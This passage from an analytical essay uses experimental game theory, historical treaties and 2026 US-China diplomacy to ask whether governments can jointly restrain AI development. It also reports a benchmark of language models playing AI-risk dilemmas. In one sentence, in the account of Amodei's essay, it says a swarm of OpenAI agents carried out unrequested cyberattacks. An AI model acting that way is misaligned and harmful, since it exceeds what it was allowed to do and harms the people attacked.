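| Incentive, from low to high | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
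|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
| Loss from being exploited | 38% to 36% | 50% to 48% | 56% to 55% |
| Gain from mutual cooperation | 32% to 42% | 46% to 52% | 52% to 59% |

Only the gain from mutual cooperation mattered in every group. Temptation reduced cooperation by about ten points among people who played all eight games but had no detectable effect on people who saw only one. The loss from being exploited had no significant effect in any group.

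Gächter and colleagues also re-examined the 73 one-off games in Mengel's data. When they kept only the 36 true prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation produced the highest total payoff, the effect of the loss from being exploited shrank by more than four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. An analysis of 36 games could easily miss a real effect. But the restriction is appropriate for studying restraint, because mutual restraint produces the highest total payoff in every prisoner's dilemma in the illustrative model, as long as a second adopter adds less danger than the first.

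The finding about temptation bears most directly on the growth premium. Raising the temptation payoff from 600 to 800 points tripled the gain from defecting against a cooperator, from 100 points to 300, yet at least a quarter of players still cooperated in every game. A government that watches its growth forecasts rise is probably more like the people who compared eight games than those who saw one, so it would notice the change. But even the people who compared games responded gradually as the temptation rose.

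Lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 400 to 200 increased the gain from mutual cooperation. In theory, this should not change how people play a prisoner's dilemma, because defection remains dominant. But convincing both governments that a race would end badly might still make them more restrained, even if neither changed its estimate of what it could gain by adopting AI alone.

### Required trust in assurance games

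Experimenters can use an assurance game to test directly whether people cooperate less when cooperation requires more trust. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments with a new experiment. They measured the highest chance of the other player defecting at which a player still does best by cooperating. Required trust is one minus this figure.

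In the main version of the new experiment, 70 Brown University students played 15 rounds, each against someone new. Each round showed 16 assurance games on the screen at once. Mutual cooperation always earned 90 points and mutual defection 60, while the payoffs for defecting alone and for being exploited varied from game to game. The next table shows the four games in which an exploited player got 30 points.

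| Payoff for defecting alone | Required trust | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32% | 81% | 96% |
| 45 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 65 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 85 | 86% | 51% | 21% |

All four games are assurance games, yet cooperation in the last round fell from 96% to 21% as the payoff for defecting alone rose. This is good evidence that a growth premium can undermine restraint well before it makes defecting the better choice whatever the other side does. Cooperation fell most steeply as required trust rose from 40% to 55%, close to the 50% cutoff that global games theory predicts.

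The cutoff is only approximate. In another of the 16 games, required trust was 47%, but only 40% of players cooperated in the last round. In yet another, required trust was 80%, but half of the players cooperated. Groups playing the same game also developed different habits. In one game with a required trust of 44%, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

The differences between the games grew as players gained experience. In the first round, half the players cooperated even in the game that required 86% trust, but most of them stopped after meeting players who didn't cooperate. Two governments might similarly begin with some goodwill and lose it if cooperation requires a lot of trust.

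Cooperation also depended on the setting. It was much more common when Dal Bó and colleagues gave new groups one game per round instead of 16. In one of these games, which required 62% trust, cooperation rose over time to a high level. In the earlier experiments, cooperation in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90% in games that required at least 50% trust. Some of this variation arose because some experiments paired the same people more often, and people who expected to meet again cooperated more. Rival governments deal with each other constantly, so they might cooperate at levels of required trust that would deter strangers.

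Required trust also does not measure how much is at stake. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) had 192 people play 75 rounds of one of three assurance games. All three required 80% trust, but they differed in how much a player lost by choosing wrongly given what the other player was likely to do. Groups abandoned cooperation more readily when this loss was larger. If the result also holds for states, raising every payoff in proportion could weaken restraint without changing the required trust.

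A later experiment casts doubt on this explanation. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports that a larger penalty for the wrong choice had no effect when relative riskiness, or how widely one option's payoffs varied compared with the other's, stayed the same. Changing the relative riskiness altered behaviour sharply. Players seem wary of an option that could turn out very well or very badly, and restraint looks like such an option to a state that fears being left behind.

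### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, players know exactly what each outcome will cost them. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten people could each contribute money to prevent a catastrophe. If their total fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss. When players knew the threshold, most groups contributed enough. When they knew only the range in which it lay, contributions collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

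Suppose, for example, that two states develop AI in small steps, each worth 0.5 units to the state that takes it. If they take more than 100 steps between them, a catastrophe happens and each state loses 40 units. If both know this and have already taken 100 steps, restraint is an equilibrium, because a state that took another step would gain 0.5 units and lose 40.

Now suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 steps. This uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each step in this range adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.4 to each state. A state that takes the step gains 0.5, so it keeps going. But the two states together lose 0.8 from each step, so both would be better off if both stopped.

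The states can stop again if research narrows the range to less than 80 steps, because a state then loses more than 0.5 from each step it takes. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line. Groups mostly cooperated when uncertainty about the threshold was small and mostly failed when it was large.

Uncertainty about growth works differently from uncertainty about the limit. Suppose the states know that the limit is 100 steps, but each step might be worth either 0.1 or 0.9. Crossing the limit would still mean a loss of 40, so neither state would do it. Growth affects the reward for each step, and a state can value an uncertain reward at roughly its average. Uncertainty about the limit spreads one large danger over many steps, so the risk at each step looks too small to worry about. Barrett and Dannenberg's result therefore gives no reason to think that shared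 uncertainty about growth would destroy restraint, although governments with different private estimates of growth could still fail to trust each other.

The result is more worrying for an agreement that limits AI capabilities. If nobody knows roughly where the danger begins, as in Polborn's model, each advance may seem worth the small added risk. Negotiators could choose an arbitrary limit, but crossing it would not itself cause a catastrophe, so they would need another penalty for breaking it.

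### From volunteers to governments

The players in these experiments were mostly students and online workers who made their choices alone and for small sums. In the AI race experiment, they had two minutes for each decision. Gächter and colleagues cite evidence that higher stakes make little difference in similar games, but no experiment can put a country's survival at risk, and players who suffer a laboratory catastrophe lose only a bonus.

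Cooperation rates also depend on who is playing. In the same eight prisoner's dilemmas, Nottingham students cooperated 37% of the time and Mechanical Turk workers 49%. There is no reason to expect governments to match either group. But both groups cooperated less when temptation rose and more when mutual cooperation was worth more, so the direction of these effects is more likely to hold for governments than their size.

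Some effects are also more likely to carry over to states than others. Required trust depends on what a player could gain or lose and on what the player expects the other to do, so it should matter even to a government that cares only about itself. Cooperation in one-off prisoner's dilemmas is harder to extend to states, because it probably depends on goodwill. Most volunteers, unlike states with a high rivalry weight, have nothing against the other player. Hostile governments would probably cooperate much less in a prisoner's dilemma than the 23% to 60% that Charness and colleagues observed.

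Other differences make the laboratory results too pessimistic about cooperation. Most of the players could not talk to each other, inspect each other's choices or agree on penalties. Some paid little attention. In the experiment where each participant played only one game, participants tended to expect the other player to choose the option labeled "A" regardless of the payoffs, which may be why temptation seemed not to matter to them. Governments have staff who study the payoffs, and greater skill does not necessarily lead to more defection. Among the students whom Charness and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, expected less cooperation from others but cooperated slightly more themselves.

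### Language models as players

Researchers have also put AI models in these games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks. GPT-5.1 created the scenarios by turning risks from a catalogue into situations that fit six standard games. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice.

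Each model answered for both sides. Cobben and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it led to the highest total payoff, which in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt (an assurance game) means cooperating.

| Model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperated in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
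| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Two governments that asked different models for advice could get opposite recommendations about the same dilemma. The models' choices also do not follow the payoffs closely. A player that cared only about its own payoff would never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but might in a stag hunt. Yet five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemmas than in the stag hunts. The stories differ between games, so the wording may explain some of this difference. Cobben and colleagues also tried five ways of changing the games to encourage cooperation, and adding a mediator worked best.

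A high score does not show that a model gives good strategic advice. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating counts as the correct answer, even though it leaves the user worse off than defecting would, whatever the rival does. A model might cooperate because its developer trained it to avoid harm, and a model that defects might be serving its user's stated interests. The results also go out of date quickly. Providers had withdrawn two of the models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests.

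The benchmark does not show how a model would respond to a larger growth premium, because Cobben and colleagues did not vary the gain from defecting while keeping the story the same. Doing so would take little work and would show whether each model switches its choice once the gain reaches a certain size, and what that size is. The scenarios also tell the model how both sides rank the outcomes. A government deciding whether to restrain its use of AI would first have to work out that ranking from disputed estimates of growth and danger, and a model advising it could get the ranking wrong.

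## What past restraint and the AI diplomacy of 2026 reveal

Governments have often had to decide whether to give up something profitable or militarily useful, with far more at stake than volunteers playing for a bonus. If the theory is right, restraint should have lasted only where the gain from breaking it was small compared with the harm.

### Ozone and carbon

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Ten years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the two agreements. By then, 183 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol and CFC emissions had fallen by more than 95%. Over 130 countries had ratified Kyoto, but the United States had refused,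 China had no obligations under it, and many countries with obligations were not meeting them.

Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to what each agreement was worth to the United States. The ozone estimates below are from the US Environmental Protection Agency, as reproduced in Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*, and the carbon estimates are from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The two studies use different years' dollars, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

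| Agreement | Cost to the United States | US benefit if every party complies | US benefit if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Kyoto | $325 billion | $12 billion | about zero |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on giving up CFCs for good, even if no other country had followed. Restraint did not depend on trust, which makes this a harmony game. Cutting carbon on Kyoto's terms would have cost the country about 27 times what it gained even with full compliance, so better inspection would not have resolved the deadlock.

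So neither case was a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Sunstein thinks climate change itself may well be one, and that a different treaty that included developing countries and allowed worldwide trading of emission permits would serve the world's interest. The same danger can therefore produce different games, depending on what an agreement requires of each side.

A common rival explanation for restraint on CFCs is that American companies had found substitutes. Substitutes reduce what a country gives up, so they explain why the gain from defecting was small. The nearest equivalent for AI would be ordinary systems that delivered most of the growth without the dangers of superintelligence.

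Enforcement is a more serious rival explanation for why countries complied with the Montreal Protocol. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on enforcement and on leakage, the risk that a polluting industry moves to a country outside the agreement. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. These restrictions might explain why countries with much less to gain than the US from acting alone also complied, which the US figures cannot explain.

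In a reply to Sunstein, *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), Daniel Magraw questioned the use of cost-benefit analysis and asked what else motivates the United States. According to the editors' summary of Sunstein's shorter 2008 version, Magraw also complained that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems. Errors in the estimates need not undermine Sunstein's explanation, since it depends only on how officials saw the costs at the time. The explanation would be more doubtful if officials had decided first and then looked for numbers to justify the decision.

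### Biological weapons and the Soviet exception

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Cheap biological weapons would also have helped weaker countries more than a superpower. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, permanently banned developing or holding such weapons but had no system of inspection.

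The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its weapons programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

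Biological weapons add nothing to a country's output, so a theory based only on economic growth would have predicted that the Soviet Union would comply with the ban. Soviet leaders may have seen enough military value in the weapons to want them whatever the Americans did. They may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe this suspicion in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that US intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a secret American effort. It is unclear from the record which motive mattered more. Inspections of American laboratories might have helped if it was suspicion, but the ban needed penalties if it was military value.

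The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations in the 1980s but did not rebuild its own arsenal. Its restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint, and this independence is what one would expect in a harmony game. The ban's survival is therefore weak evidence on whether a threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement.

Seventeen years passed between the Soviet signature and Pasechnik's defection. If a country secretly adopted AI for that long and grew 3 percentage points faster each year as a result, its economy would end up about two-thirds larger than under mutual restraint. An economic boom would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, but a government that used AI only for weapons or research might conceal that use for years.

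### Japan abandons isolation

From the 1630s, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns confined European trade to a small Dutch post at Nagasaki and kept out most foreign influence. This restraint lasted, but no rival had promised anything in return, and foreign technology posed no catastrophic risk to everyone. The case can therefore show only what happens to a state that is left behind.

By Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per person rose from about 2.5 times Japan's in 1820 to 4.3 times in 1870, because it grew only about one percentage point a year faster. If one economy outgrew another by 10 points a year, the same relative shift would take about five and a half years, and at 30 points it would take about two.

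Japanese officials knew about the military side of this gap well before they changed course. They had heard how easily Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and in 1844 the Dutch king advised them to open the country. They relaxed an order to fire on foreign ships but kept the country isolated. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships, and Japan signed a treaty when he returned with a larger force the next year. The far-reaching reforms came after a civil war brought a new government to power in 1868. It abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription, built railways and sent many of its leaders abroad to study Western institutions. By 1913 income per person had nearly doubled.

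Coercion explains the first treaty better than growth does. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated in 2005 that trade raised Japan's income by no more than 8–9% in the early years, and Japanese rulers had passed up that gain for two centuries. But coercion does not explain how far the reforms went. Britain had forced China to open its ports a decade before Perry reached Japan, and China changed much less. Western navies bombarded the Japanese domains of Satsuma and Chōshū in 1863 and 1864, and these two domains went on to lead the new government. Their leaders had seen what the gap between Japan and the West meant in practice and concluded that Japan had to close it.

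### Which cases are missing

These cases fit the theory fairly well, but the choice of cases makes it look better supported than it is. Governments rarely sign agreements that would require them to give up a great deal, so most treaties on record concern things their signatories could do without. Bans that nobody proposed because everyone expected them to fail leave little historical record.

None of the cases combines fast economic growth with a risk of sudden catastrophe for both sides. Kyoto comes closest, since burning less carbon was expensive and the harm was shared, but climate damage is gradual and no country could gain global dominance by emitting first. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons have chosen not to, despite their military value, which is evidence against the view that private gain alone decides whether states hold back. American protection reduced what some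 of these states lost by holding back, while inspections and sanctions made cheating riskier for others.

### What American leaders have offered

There is no completed case of AI restraint to study, so the only evidence is what decision-makers say and the little they have done. A government that would hold back if its rival did is not in deadlock, but one that would refuse even then gives negotiators no basis for an agreement.

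In 2025 and early 2026, American officials mostly described AI as a contest to win. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several of their statements. The White House's AI Action Plan promised that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Vice President J. D. Vance feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. His objection was to falling behind, so it would no longer apply if China paused too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of AI imperfectly aligned with human aims. But he was also describing a race, so his statement doesn't show what he would do if China stopped.

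President Trump changed his position on AI oversight several times in 2026 but remained concerned about China. Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) reports that in May he postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new AI models because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. He signed a weaker version in June. In September, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

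After the midterm elections, Trump sounded more open to guardrails on AI. He was willing to accept them in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which Reuters covered in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But he did not want regulation to leave the United States far behind China, the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), and he described the race as one between only those two countries.

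This comes close to an assurance preference, but the condition is about rank. Trump said that the United States could accept some limits as long as it did not end up a distant second, not that it would stop if China stopped. The country ahead can like an agreement that freezes both sides where they are because it preserves its lead, even if it isn't worried about catastrophe. The same agreement may look much worse to the country behind.

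Growth is surprisingly absent from these remarks. The Action Plan mentions economic benefits without quantifying them, and Trump talks about winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it is "game over" if the United States does not win in AI, but the danger he described was someone using AI to create a disease far worse than Covid. American officials may privately expect a large growth premium, but their public statements are better evidence of a high rivalry weight.

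### China's position and the talks

China has called for cooperation more consistently. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In November 2026 Xi Jinping called for countries to work together on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that competition in AI is not zero-sum and that many American technology companies wrongly treat it as winner-take-all. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has written an article on the need to study and prevent risks from frontier technologies, though Ferguson reads it as a sign of insecurity about the American lead.

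None of this is an offer to forgo growth. In August 2025 the Chinese government announced a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 90% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2030. A government with that aim might accept limits on the most dangerous systems, but it would probably be in deadlock over a broad ban. China's calls for cooperation are also what one would expect from any country that was behind and wanted the leader to slow down.

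Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat is meant to change China's payoffs, because reassurance alone would not make second place attractive. It could also confirm Chinese fears. Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out, and so give it a reason to act while it still could. Ferguson compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and thinks China might try to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry.

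The talks have produced channels of communication but no limits on AI. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, each country saw the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day of the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The White House still announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two presidents had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control.

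A hotline can help a state tell an accident from an attack, which reduces the danger of mistaken retaliation. Having one does not show whether either government would give up output or capability if the other did the same.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

AI company employees have been more explicit about wanting to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories describe every company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that automation.

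The signatories ask for an option to delay but do not commit to using it. The situation they describe could be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both a company that slows down alone is worse off if its rivals continue. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge would matter most in an assurance game, where the main obstacle is doubt about whether others will slow down too.

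Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further and offers some unilateral restraint. Under its three-step plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use the time to make AI safer. He says he changed his mind because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026 and because a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

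As Bauschard recounts, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. In his view, they would slow down that much regardless of what China did, but to slow down further they would need China to slow down too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI altogether. One reason is his fear that an authoritarian state would build it first, which a pause that China verifiably joined would address. Another is the benefits of AI, which even a joint pause would postpone. In the earlier essay, he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His stated preferences therefore resemble an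 assurance game if the choice is a delay, and deadlock if it is lasting abstention.

Anthropic has also acted. Parekh, in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), describes a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate, from earlier in the year, that others would match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of the shorter lead or a twelfth of the longer one, which is a real loss but would leave the company ahead. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. One would expect that difference from a company willing to go further if its rivals had to do the same.

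In May, Anthropic urged the United States to secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI, partly through controls on chip exports. Amodei still wants to keep those controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. The controls make a slowdown less risky for the United States, but they also give China less reason to believe that a joint slowdown would serve both countries.

Some opponents of a pause would object even if China joined it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued against pausing AI since an open letter first proposed it in 2023, chiefly because a delay would sacrifice economic growth and scientific progress. A government that shared this concern about the forgone dividend, and thought the danger small, would be in deadlock, preferring no pause to a joint one.

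### Is the race worth running?

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, think governments have misjudged what they would gain from winning the AI race. They see no point at which the United States or China would have won, short of conquering or permanently disabling the other. Knowledge spreads to competitors, so leads do not last. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the method secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also see few of the network effects in AI that let an early leader keep its customers in some other technology markets.

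They weigh this small and temporary gain against the dangers of racing, which include pre-emptive war, attacks by rogue groups and human extinction. They add that talk of a race can create one, because each side treats the other's investment as evidence of hostile intent. If they are right about the payoffs, the great powers are in an assurance game or even a harmony game, and much of the problem is that the powers believe otherwise.

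Arbel and Tokson give good evidence that rivals copy AI models quickly. If a country's economy grew 10 percentage points a year faster than its rival's, a four-month head start would put it only about 3% ahead. But rapid copying reduces only the reward for being first, so most of the growth that countries would forgo through restraint is still at stake. Arbel and Tokson accept this, since they want development to continue with more care and never propose that countries give it up.

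The main threat to their argument is AI that improves itself, which could turn a short lead into a long one. They expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity limiting the pace, but acknowledge that some advantages, such as in the machines that make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. They were writing in May, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI's contribution to its own development had made progress drastically faster. Both countries could still speed up and keep copying each other, so this does not refute their argument, but it makes a government less likely to bet that falling behind would be harmless.

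### Why public statements are weak evidence

As in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, even a state that plans to defect has a reason to sound cooperative. A state preparing to negotiate also has a reason to sound reluctant, because it can then demand more in return for agreeing. Trump ruled out progress on guardrails hours before a summit that led to a hotline. He may have been bargaining, he may have changed his mind, or he may have considered hotlines unimportant.

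Speakers also have other audiences, such as voters and investors. Xiao pointed out to the Global Times that Trump's softer remarks came just after the midterms, when many Americans opposed new data centres and wanted stricter rules. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A rule that slows every company can suit the one in front. Amodei may be sincere, but his essays would be stronger evidence if they had come from a company that was behind.

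A state would welcome a binding agreement in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The games differ in whether it would keep to the agreement if it could break it unnoticed. Politicians are unlikely to answer that question honestly, and nobody put it to Trump. CBS instead asked him whether the United States should accept the dangers of AI to stay ahead of China. A sincere offer of mutual restraint can therefore rule out deadlock, but it cannot show that trust would be enough to sustain an agreement.

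Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to have assurance preferences or to be in a prisoner's dilemma. If a government of the first type would call for joint guardrails 90% of the time and one of the second type 80%, such a call raises the observer's estimate that the government has assurance preferences only from 50% to 53%. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be more revealing, because a government that meant to cheat would have much more to lose from it. If 60% of the first type and 10% of the second would admit inspectors, doing so would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

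Even actions that require sacrifice can mislead if they bring some other reward. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, according to Parekh. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but a company that profits from appearing restrained has not shown how much it would give up for genuine restraint. The governments have shown even less, since neither the United States nor China has yet accepted a limit on AI that would make it lose much growth if the other side cheated.
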